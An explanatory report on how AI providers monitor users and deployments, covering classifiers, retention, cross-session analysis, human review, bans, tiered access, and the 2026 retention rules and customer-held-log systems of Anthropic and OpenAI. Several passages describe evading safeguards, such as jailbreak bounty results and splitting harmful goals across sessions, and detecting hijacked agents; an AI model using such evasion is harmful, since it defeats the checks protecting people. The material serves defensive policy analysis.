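# Opt-in, flagged and tiered monitoring of AI users and deployments

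## What monitoring of AI use consists of, and four ways to decide who gets more of it

The most capable AI models run on servers that their developers or large cloud companies control. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, or uses a firm's software that has Anthropic's Claude built in, text goes to such a server and the model's reply comes back. The provider can therefore examine what people ask, what the model answers and, when the model works as an agent that runs code or operates other software, what it does. Any such examination, by software or staff, is monitoring. Providers monitor to catch misuse such as computer break-ins, extortion, work on biological or chemical weapons, and sexual images of children. The steps they then take to limit use, such as blocking a request, switching the user to a weaker model or closing an account, are controls.

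Most people whose requests pass through these systems mean no harm, and many enter confidential information. So providers have to decide how closely to monitor requests, and whether to monitor everyone equally closely.

### Five layers, from a single request to a closed account

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, an automated system that scores a request or an answer for signs of prohibited use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads the request and then the answer as the model produces it. Testers who earned bounties for breaking the system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for an older design that judged requests and answers separately. That is about half the rate, though two cases give only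 a rough estimate. OpenAI also uses classifiers that watch a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer part-way, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Classifiers like these can detect harm that shows in one exchange, but they miss a plan in which every request looks ordinary. They expose little of what users write, because software does the reading and the provider can delete the text and keep only the score.

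Retention, the storage of prompts and answers after the model has processed them, lets the provider check a complaint or see what an account did before it drew attention. It detects nothing by itself. OpenAI by default logs all use of its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier scores. Stored text can leak, and governments can ask for it. Anthropic, for example, handles law enforcement requests that may cover the content of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Some business customers therefore negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them.

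Cross-session analysis examines many requests together, across time or accounts, to find patterns that no single request shows. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples: a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and a state-sponsored espionage campaign. *Magnet* (2026) tested nine models and found that harmful goals split across separate sessions got through in 37.4% of attempts on average, although splitting made little difference for some models. Cross-session analysis is also more intrusive, because it joins scattered requests into a record of what a person or company has been working on.

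Human review follows automated screening. At Microsoft, classifiers in the Azure OpenAI service grade content by severity, other software looks at how often and how seriously a customer's requests break the rules, and authorised employees may then assess whatever those two steps have flagged. A reviewer can determine things that a score does not show, such as whether a request for attack code belongs to a security test that the target has commissioned. Human review also intrudes more on the individual than any other layer. Anthropic gives staff no access to stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and the company records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

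The last part of monitoring is control over accounts. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk, returns errors and sends a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds, and usually cuts off access if the requests continue for another seven days. It may also delay a suspect user's answer while it runs extra checks. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million (Anthropic, 2026) in the previous half-year. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of the appeals, up from 3%. These figures do not measure misuse of the models, since they include accounts that broke other terms, such as the rules on supported regions. They also do not give an error rate, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the other bans were mistakes.

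A ban also fails if the person comes back. OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which they can do reliably only if they know who those users are. This layer therefore gives providers a reason to verify identity by checking documents or registry records before granting access. Doing so reveals a name, whereas an account number might have been enough for the earlier layers.

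### Watching a user and watching a deployment

A hospital that offers patients a chat service built on GPT-5 looks like one customer to OpenAI. The chat service is a deployment, meaning one setting in which a model runs. Other examples are a company's workspace and a group of agents that a developer runs internally. A provider can monitor the deployment or the individual people using it, and that choice determines who bears the consequences when something looks wrong.

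Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can lose access to certain models because of suspicious security-related traffic if it has not attached an identifier to each end user. If it has, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The identifier can be a scrambled email address, so OpenAI can single out a user without learning their name.

Privacy settings also apply to deployments. OpenAI sets retention for an organisation or a single project within it, and Anthropic sets it by workspace, so the same engineer may leave a 30-day record in one project and none in another. An arrangement that exempts a company from monitoring therefore also exempts everyone who uses its accounts, including a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password.

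### Four rules

Universal monitoring examines every user and deployment in the same way. To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI scans every image and file that customers submit to its main API services. It keeps suspected images for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR).

Flagged monitoring means examining use more closely only after a signal of possible misuse. When a consumer deletes a Claude conversation, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. If automated systems have flagged the conversation as a violation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep the text for up to two years and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven.

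In opt-in monitoring, a user or customer agrees to closer examination, usually in return for access or fewer blocked requests. For example, security professionals who want OpenAI's specialist cyber models submit an application for review.

An exemption means lighter examination for a vetted customer. Microsoft, for example, lets customers apply for modified abuse monitoring if their data is highly confidential, or if they don't have the right to let Microsoft store it and have staff read it. They must also meet extra criteria.

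Real systems mix these rules, often for the same customer. Most commonly, a classifier scores every conversation, and the score decides which ones staff may open. Exemptions tend to remove some layers of monitoring and leave others in place. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible businesses can get a temporary ZDR arrangement for its most powerful models. This changes only how Anthropic stores and reviews data, and real-time classifiers still score all traffic. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR on particular models from a named customer, after written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then retain and read what its classifiers flag.

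Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can face stricter controls at another layer of monitoring. OpenAI applies the same thresholds for suspicious cyber activity to them as to others, but it also blocks individual requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer, because it has no stored history to consult later. Whether a provider monitors everyone therefore usually differs by layer.

### The case for watching everyone, and the case for choosing

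Monitoring that starts only after a suspicious signal can miss misuse by people nobody suspects, because a careful misuser spreads the work over ordinary-looking requests. Unless the provider keeps every user's requests, the earlier ones may be gone by the time a flag appears. Vetting has a similar weakness, because it describes a customer only as of the day of the check. An attacker who knows that some class of customer receives less scrutiny also has a reason to get into that class.

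Even universal monitoring covers only people who use the service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and finds commercial technology in production for fifteen of them. It finds that they work against users of low to medium capability and a company that cooperates, but rates none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

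The case for monitoring some users more than others rests on the burden that monitoring places on the harmless majority. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike oversight of a developer's training runs, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. An earlier version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers added 23% to the computing bill and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. OpenAI accepts that its cyber checks will sometimes flag legitimate security research, and says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, which block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, can create friction for benign users.

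These arguments apply to different layers of monitoring. There is little to object to in software that scores every request without storing it, but having staff read everyone's conversations is hard to defend. The main dispute is over the layers in between, retention and cross-session analysis, and it depends on how much serious misuse can't be detected in any single request. If most of it can't, providers need stored records from people who have done nothing suspicious.

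### Why a good classifier flags mostly harmless people

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious users and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 harmless users, each of whom is a false positive (a legitimate user or request wrongly flagged). Malicious users make up under 1% of the 10,089 users flagged, so a provider that banned everyone flagged would ban about 111 harmless users for each malicious one.

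Because misuse is rare, most users on the list are harmless. A classifier that caught all 100 malicious users would add ten names to the list, but the 9,999 harmless users would still be on it.

Published results show the same effect. Malicious queries make up about 8% of the total in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a far higher share than in the example, but only 44% of the flagged queries in its illustration are malicious. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that an outsider has taken over, one detector ranked an attack above a harmless run 88% of the time. When it was set to catch 80% of attacks, about 8% of its alarms were true if 2% of runs were attacks, and only 0.4% were true if 0.1% of runs were attacks. A much simpler word-counting detector did far better on the same data, so the figures depend heavily on the method. The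 first detector flagged 12% of plainly harmless runs but 39% of the harmless runs chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. If classifiers for human misuse behave the same way, false positives will fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and biologists.

Few providers would want to act on a list that is 99% wrong. Having staff review it, at ten minutes per person listed, would take almost 1,700 hours, nearly all of them spent reading the conversations of harmless people. A second stage of review therefore applies a slower and more accurate check only to what the first has flagged. If that check has the same 90% and 1% rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the numbers change as follows.

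| | Malicious users | Harmless users | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Left after the first check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Left after the second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Reviewers now have about 180 people to look at, which is 30 hours' work. In the terms of *Agentic Security* (2026), each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged person is malicious by its likelihood ratio, the catch rate divided by the false-positive rate. The ratio here is 90 at both stages, and the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The second stage misses nine of the malicious users that the first stage flagged, and it cannot recover the ten that the first stage missed.

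This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two stages make errors independently. Two classifiers from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and if they always did, the second would add nothing. *Agentic Security* calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency". A good second stage therefore uses a different kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that simple probes, which read the model's internal activity, pick up signals that complement those of separately trained text classifiers, and their final system combines the two.

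In an earlier version of that system, a classifier about a third the size of the second one screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. It could flag that much because a flag led only to a closer automated check, which users didn't notice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for Google's models. A probe handles the clear cases, and a language model that needs more compute judges those whose scores fall between two thresholds.

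Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million. If 100 of the million were malicious and the system caught them all, four flags in five would still be false. Assuming independent errors, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag at a 1% error rate, and about a 5% chance at 0.05%. This is a reason for providers to reserve account controls for repeated signals, as OpenAI does with its thresholds.

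### Proposals to sort access into tiers

Another way to improve the odds is to give fewer people access to the capabilities worth misusing and monitor those people more closely. A tier here is a level of access with its own entry checks, permissions and monitoring.

The idea goes back to the early 2020s, when researchers were arguing over whether developers should publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which the developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface it controls, so it can monitor use and withdraw access. Irene Solaiman described a gradient of release from fully closed to fully open, and Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended staged or gated access for the most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) builds on all three but moves decisions about access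 from the developer to regulators or a standards body.

Their bottom tier, for learning, contains models with deliberately limited capabilities that anyone may use anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, requires registration and, as capability rises, identity verification and usage monitoring. The top tier gives vetted organisations access to the most capable systems, with full logging. Each system is assessed on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which it operates, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. It goes into the highest tier that any of these four measures indicates, so a company cannot keep a powerful model out of the top tier by calling it educational.

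Under this scheme, the amount of monitoring depends mainly on which model a person uses and hardly at all on what the person has done. No one keeps records on a student using a small model, for example. Leaving the bottom tier unmonitored is reasonable only while the limit on capability holds, and Toh and Jain warn that one common measure of capability, the computing power used in training, drifts as methods improve.

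A related proposal is based on know-your-customer rules, which require banks to identify their clients. Ansari traces it to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who wanted cloud companies to identify customers that rent computing power for advanced AI development. He thinks it would be hard to extend to everyday use of models, because training customers are few, large and easy to identify, while finished models receive huge numbers of requests, many of them generated by software.

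*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) puts the tiers inside the model. Anyone could download the weights and use the public capabilities, and a secret key would unlock the rest for authorised users. The developer would still choose who receives a key but could not monitor what a key-holder did with the model on a private machine.

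## Who must let the provider keep prompts for 30 days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. It announced that it would keep every prompt and answer from both models for 30 days, even for businesses that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic promised not to train models on this text or use it for anything unrelated to safety. The rule extends to later models of similar capability, which Anthropic designates as Covered Models. By November, the list included versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

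The provider keeps every request sent to a Covered Model for 30 days, even if the customer has a ZDR agreement. The agreement still prevents retention for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The rule applies wherever the customer buys access, including through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned the research firm's clients that using a Covered Model voids a ZDR agreement for that traffic, and that they could not opt out.

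The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary Claude accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or for businesses on standard terms. It affected only the businesses that had negotiated less monitoring, and it put them on roughly the same footing as everyone else.

### Why Anthropic wants the record, and who can open it

Anthropic's main reason is that cross-session analysis, which can catch a harmful project split into ordinary-looking pieces, needs stored text.

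Such analysis can also reveal theft. A criminal can take over a business customer's account, or steal the key its software uses to call the model, and then use Claude to attack that customer's systems, staff or clients. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. This is probably the argument most likely to persuade a business, since the business is the victim. However, the evidence is Anthropic's own account of a small number of cases.

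The stored text has a further use, which is to help Anthropic find and correct false positives.

Under Anthropic's usual access rules, only a few approved reviewers can read the text, and every access is logged. Eligible organisations can also manage the encryption keys themselves and receive audit logs of access. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Reuters reporter Juby Babu noted on June 10 that Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years.

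Anthropic has loosened its description of these protections since June. The original version of its help article, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, let employees open a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing, and said that reviewers' tools prevented exporting, copying or downloading. The current version gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of a reason for review and no longer includes the sentence about copying. The exception to deletion once covered data in a safety investigation, and now covers data that automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's separate page on Covered Models still has the narrower exception. Reviewers may still work as they did in June, but the current article gives customers fewer written assurances.

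A company can limit what it hands over by confining retention to one workspace, a section of its account with its own settings. An administrator uses the data retention page in Anthropic's console to turn retention on for the workspace where staff will use the new models. The other workspaces keep ZDR. Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model, which implies that requests to older models from that workspace lose it too. It is therefore sensible to create a separate workspace and keep as much confidential work out of it as possible. Customers of Microsoft's cloud have to create a separate subscription for the same purpose.

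### What businesses objected to

Microsoft, which sells Claude models through its cloud, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch. Babu, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft's lawyers were assessing the retention terms over concerns about customer data and confidential information. Staff could still use Microsoft's own tools and other partners' models, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

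The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Each test would have left a copy of the questions on Anthropic's servers. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports, without giving a number, that many businesses also declined to use the model.

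The sharpest complaints came from customers of Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that sells access to models from several developers. Until June, Bedrock customers' prompts stayed inside AWS, and no developer saw them. To use Fable 5, customers had to switch on a setting that shared their text with Anthropic, and AWS warned them that the text "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Chris Farris of the security firm Securosis argued that this removed the reason to buy through Bedrock, which was to have a neutral party between the customer and the developer.

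InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic became a sub-processor, meaning another firm that handles personal data on a supplier's behalf. A regulated company therefore had to amend contracts, update the list of sub-processors it gives clients and review its legal basis for every task it sent to the model. Hospitals and insurers in the United States had a harder problem, because they may not share patient data without a contract called a business associate agreement, and the one they had was with AWS. European firms worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that can make American companies hand over data they hold, and one German practitioner called the change a deal breaker.

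AWS also gave security teams no advance notice of the sharing setting, which went live in the same minute as the models. Security software that watched for ordinary Bedrock activity would not have caught someone switching it on, because the change appeared in a different log. A company could block the setting across its organisation, but only if someone had found the instructions in a subsection of the documentation.

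These objections vary in strength. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that finance, health and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data breaks privacy rules, including the European Union's data protection regulation. InfoQ's list suggests that the obstacle for many firms was slow, expensive paperwork, and that the strongest legal barrier concerned patient data. Forrester pointed out that a White House order on sharing new models with the government also uses a 30-day period, and put "safety monitoring" next to "potential government visibility". That order covers access to models before their release, not customers' prompts, so the shared 30-day period is weak evidence of a link.

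However, a court can override a provider's deletion policy. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because it had never held their data. A promise to limit who may read stored logs does not give customers the same protection.

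Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report. In it, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. The next week OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR on its most capable models.

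### The exemption of September 2026

On September 1, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced that eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR until it has finished Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring logs in the customer's own cloud. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the exemption alongside the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that require retention.

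The exemption is temporary and covers a customer's own internal business applications, although Anthropic lets the makers of certain products built on Claude extend it to their own eligible clients. Willing's headline includes Mythos, but Anthropic's terms mention only the Fable models. Security teams with access to Mythos must still accept retention, as must those in the verified-access programmes for security work. Customers without the exemption remain under the 30-day rule.

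Exempt customers are still subject to the real-time classifiers and the Usage Policy, and Anthropic can still act against their accounts. It can also change or withdraw the exemption, for example after misuse.

Eligibility depends on whether a customer's privacy or regulatory duties make it difficult for Anthropic to hold its data. This reflects the burden of retention on the customer and has little to do with how likely misuse is. For example, a bank's duty of confidentiality does not make its API keys harder to steal. Anthropic may well choose customers with strong security, but that is not the published test.

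Bedrock has also changed, and AWS no longer shares customers' text with model developers, according to its *Data retention*. It keeps prompts and answers from the Fable models for up to 30 days inside its own systems, and its own staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires. Customers can limit this retention to a single project, where older Claude models still leave no record, unlike in an Anthropic workspace. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can have ZDR on Bedrock too. The new arrangement resolves Farris's complaint, but it probably makes it harder to connect an attacker's activity on Bedrock with the same attacker's accounts elsewhere, since no single company now holds both sets of text.

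### How OpenAI's arrangements differ

OpenAI keeps logs of API use for 30 days by default, which is similar to Anthropic's rule, and can keep them longer when the law requires it or to protect its services or other people. The two companies differ in how customers can get an exemption. OpenAI offers two exemptions, both subject to its approval, for its most capable models as well as older ones.

Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's prompts and answers out of the abuse logs but leaves every platform feature working, including those that store text for the customer's use, such as saved conversations that software can resume later. ZDR also keeps text out of the abuse logs, and it switches off that storage in the main text services. Some features, such as file uploads and batch jobs, are not eligible for ZDR, and OpenAI may store the files and jobs until the customer deletes them.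 In return for either exemption, the customer must make sure that its users follow OpenAI's policies. ChatGPT's consumer plans, including the paid ones, offer neither exemption.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a named customer on particular models, after written notice. It calls this Safety Retention. Even then, OpenAI stores only what its classifiers flag as a possible violation.

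This is far less intrusive than keeping everything, but it detects less. Anthropic stores all the text and searches it for patterns, whereas Safety Retention captures only requests that look suspicious individually, so it would capture nothing from a campaign of innocent-looking requests. OpenAI also cannot recover what the customer sent before the notice. The notice would warn a customer that was misusing the model, but it would do less harm if the culprit is one employee or an outsider with a stolen key, because the notice goes to the company.

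In terms of the four rules, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Text the provider keeps for monitoring | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Covered Models | Everyone's, for 30 days | Universal retention, with human review after a flag |
| Anthropic, older models under a ZDR agreement | None | Exemption |
| Anthropic, interim ZDR on Fable models | None | Exemption |
| OpenAI, default API logs | All API customers', for up to 30 days | Universal, unless OpenAI approves an exemption |
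| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR | None, apart from suspected child abuse images | Exemption |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged text from named customers | Flagged |

Anthropic's rule for Covered Models also works as opt-in monitoring for a business that had ZDR, because the business can refuse and use a weaker model instead. Microsoft's staff were in that position in June. Consumers never had this choice, because Anthropic keeps their conversations whichever model they use.

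### What an exemption gives up

Once prompts are deleted, the provider mainly loses the ability to analyze activity across sessions. It cannot connect a question on Monday about a weakness in a company's software with one on Thursday about remote access. Deletion can also hurt innocent customers, because a reviewer looking at a flagged request cannot see earlier requests that might have cleared them.

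Customers can keep their own records, and many regulated firms do. Those records help against a dishonest employee who works through the company's software, but much less against a thief who uses a stolen key to send requests from a computer outside the company's systems. The company might notice a larger bill without being able to tell what the extra requests were for.

There seems to be no published case of misuse in which the provider identified the account as one with ZDR. The closest is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole one victim's AI keys. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an online identity platform. Anthropic's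 description of the theft doesn't include the retention terms of the key's owner. A 30-day log could have shown all three weeks of activity, whereas under ZDR the provider would have had to detect the misuse from individual requests.

Apart from one attempt at distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities), every case in the same publication involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. Published misuse has therefore happened almost entirely on models that the 30-day rule doesn't cover and for which ZDR agreements still hold. This doesn't mean that retention kept attackers away from the newer models, because Fable also blocks far more security-related requests than the older models do. By August it had also been on sale for less than three months, with an interruption from June 12, when Anthropic withdrew it under a US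 export-control directive.

The lack of published cases among exempt customers is weak evidence that they are safe. Without stored text, providers have the most trouble detecting misuse spread over many requests, so few cases would come to light even if it were common. Better evidence would be the rate of stolen keys and attacks split across many requests among businesses on standard terms, whose requests Anthropic and OpenAI keep. Unless exempt firms guard their keys much better than other businesses, that rate would roughly indicate how much the providers are missing.

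## Monitoring with logs held by the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced a system to recover some of the detection lost under zero data retention (ZDR). Both systems temporarily store a business customer's prompts and answers where the provider's staff cannot read them, so that software can search many of them together for signs of misuse. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, for businesses that could not accept its 30-day retention rule.

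Suppose a thief steals the key that a bank's software uses to call a model, then asks for a script that lists which machines on a network accept remote logins. Network administrators often write such scripts, so a classifier that scores the request alone lets it through. The next requests, about an old version of a file server and about compressing a very large folder, are just as ordinary, but together the requests look like preparation for stealing the bank's files. Aleah Houze of OpenAI describes a similar series in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

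### The request under Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's existing classifiers score the thief's request when it arrives, as they do for every ZDR customer. The prompt and answer then stay in storage that the bank controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a second option, still in development that August, in which OpenAI stores the text encrypted with keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

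In either case, OpenAI's software examines the bank's related requests together. When it finds a pattern, the bank receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the text of the requests, even after an alert. The bank's security team investigates using the information in its own systems. If OpenAI has acted by mistake, the bank can appeal and choose what text to share in support.

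Staff can still see one kind of content, images flagged by OpenAI's scan for child sexual abuse material, because US law requires the company to report such material.

OpenAI's documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as a form of ZDR. Customers must set up their own storage and meet other technical and operational requirements. The documentation also describes Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off). OpenAI can impose either Private Retention or Safety Retention after written notice, but only Safety Retention requires it to point to a severe risk. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's text from the affected models in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and staff may not review the logs unless the law requires it.

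OpenAI seems to promise customers under Private Retention less than it promised in August about text on its own servers. The exception for legally required review would make little sense if nobody at OpenAI could decrypt the logs, so the company probably keeps some way to read them.

Private Retention also appears to store less than Anthropic's 30-day rule does. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. The sample gives the software some chance of finding misuse that the classifiers missed, but a poor chance of detecting a pattern across requests. If OpenAI sampled one request in 100 at random and the thief sent 20, the chance of the sample including at least two of them would be under 2%.

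### The request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's real-time classifiers would let the thief's request through too. Aminu Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the prompt and answer then go to storage in the bank's own Amazon or Google cloud account, and that the provider promptly deletes its temporary copies. The stored records can also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The bank holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and controls the audit log.

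Rachel Metz reported in November, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that customers must still keep the text for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the text. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), on Amazon Bedrock and in Google's own Claude service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the text never leaves its environment.

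If the software detects a pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case. The record lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the conversations, but contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can feed the case into the software it already uses to collect security alerts. The team then reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic has changed its account of who receives the alert. In September, it wrote that flags would go directly to the customer, whose people would "take it from there". By November, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for its most advanced models, was telling Metz that Anthropic would also receive an alert, although it could not open the related text. The two companies' systems are therefore more alike than their first announcements suggested.

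The bank's staff cannot read the stored safety records directly, because the system writes them in a protected format. Anthropic's software looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, among other things. If a thief with stolen credentials calls the model from a computer outside the bank, reviewers who have to look up the flagged conversation in the bank's own logs may find nothing. They would still have the alert, which is more than an ordinary ZDR customer would get from analysis across requests.

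Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tested it privately. Anthropic checks applicants' eligibility through a form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, and does not guarantee access. Support on Microsoft's cloud is still to come. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer, a cost Turow expects to be "immaterial".

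According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers who use Claude through Amazon have zero data retention (ZDR) through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will retain their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and it plans to let them use their own keys and storage.

The main differences between the two systems are as follows.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
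|---|---|---|
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who judges the alert | OpenAI can act on the signal, and the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer's staff, who report back to Anthropic |
| Who runs the scanning software | OpenAI | The cloud company on Bedrock and Google |
| Who else may read the text | OpenAI reviewers, for suspected child abuse images | No Anthropic or cloud company staff |

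In August, when Anthropic still kept the text itself, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research compared the two companies' approaches in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's position.

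### How software can read what staff cannot

Encryption makes text unreadable to anyone without the key. Software that searches the text for misuse has to decrypt it first, so a readable copy briefly exists in some machine's memory. Both systems must control who can access that copy.

Customer-held encryption keys protect stored files but not text that a program is processing. The customer typically keeps its key in a key management service run by its cloud company and gives one program permission to use it. The customer can see each use of the key in a log and can withdraw the permission. An employee of the AI company who obtained the stored files could not read them, but someone who controls the machine running the program might copy the text out of memory.

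Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. A related technique, remote attestation, lets an outsider check which program is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The customer's key service releases the decryption key only if this fingerprint matches that of a version the customer has approved.

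In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, presents encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation as ways to run strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone because outsiders can audit them. In its August announcement, OpenAI makes a narrower promise, that its staff lack the keys and cannot see the content, and does not explain how the scanning software is isolated.

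Tetali also lists difficulties, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Any change to the program changes its fingerprint, so a provider that wants to respond quickly to a new kind of attack must either wait for customers to approve the new version or ask them to accept updates automatically, which weakens the check. An appeal needs a person to look at the text, which the design is meant to prevent.

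Attestation also shows only which program is running, so customers still need someone to examine the program and confirm that it searches for cyberattacks and not, say, for merger plans. The narrow signal offers some protection. If OpenAI used ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take only 40 forms, too few to convey a paragraph of text. But OpenAI can still learn something about a small drug company's research from a warning about biological work there.

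Under both systems, the text is also readable while the model processes it, and the protections described above apply to what happens afterwards. Metz reported in November that OpenAI was alpha-testing "private inference", which would also hide prompts and answers from the company during processing.

### How much of the trade-off remains

Anthropic described its aim as "the best of both worlds", meaning the privacy of ZDR with the safety of monitoring across time and accounts. The privacy claim is largely justified in comparison with the June rule, since Anthropic's reviewers no longer have access to the text. But the customer gives up some privacy compared with ordinary ZDR, because a business that previously kept no record of its requests now has a 30-day archive that a hacker could steal or an opponent in a lawsuit could demand. Neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain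 those records in a suit against the AI company itself.

How well this arrangement protects safety depends on who is misusing the model. Anthropic notes that businesses have long monitored their own staff for insider risk, and that their reviewers already have clearance to see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. This works well when the business is the victim, as the bank is in the example above. It works less well when the culprit is on the security team, and not at all when management is responsible, because the business then receives the alert about its own misuse and is left to report it. A customer that controls the storage could also delete the records or withdraw the key, and the software would then have nothing to scan.

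Anthropic has some protection against a dishonest customer because it checks eligibility, still applies its usage policy, and now receives its own alert. However, it cannot read the text to check a customer's claim that an alert was false. OpenAI is better placed because it can act on the category and severity without waiting for the customer's explanation. For the large regulated firms that asked for these systems, misuse led by management is probably a smaller risk than stolen keys, which Anthropic has seen in practice.

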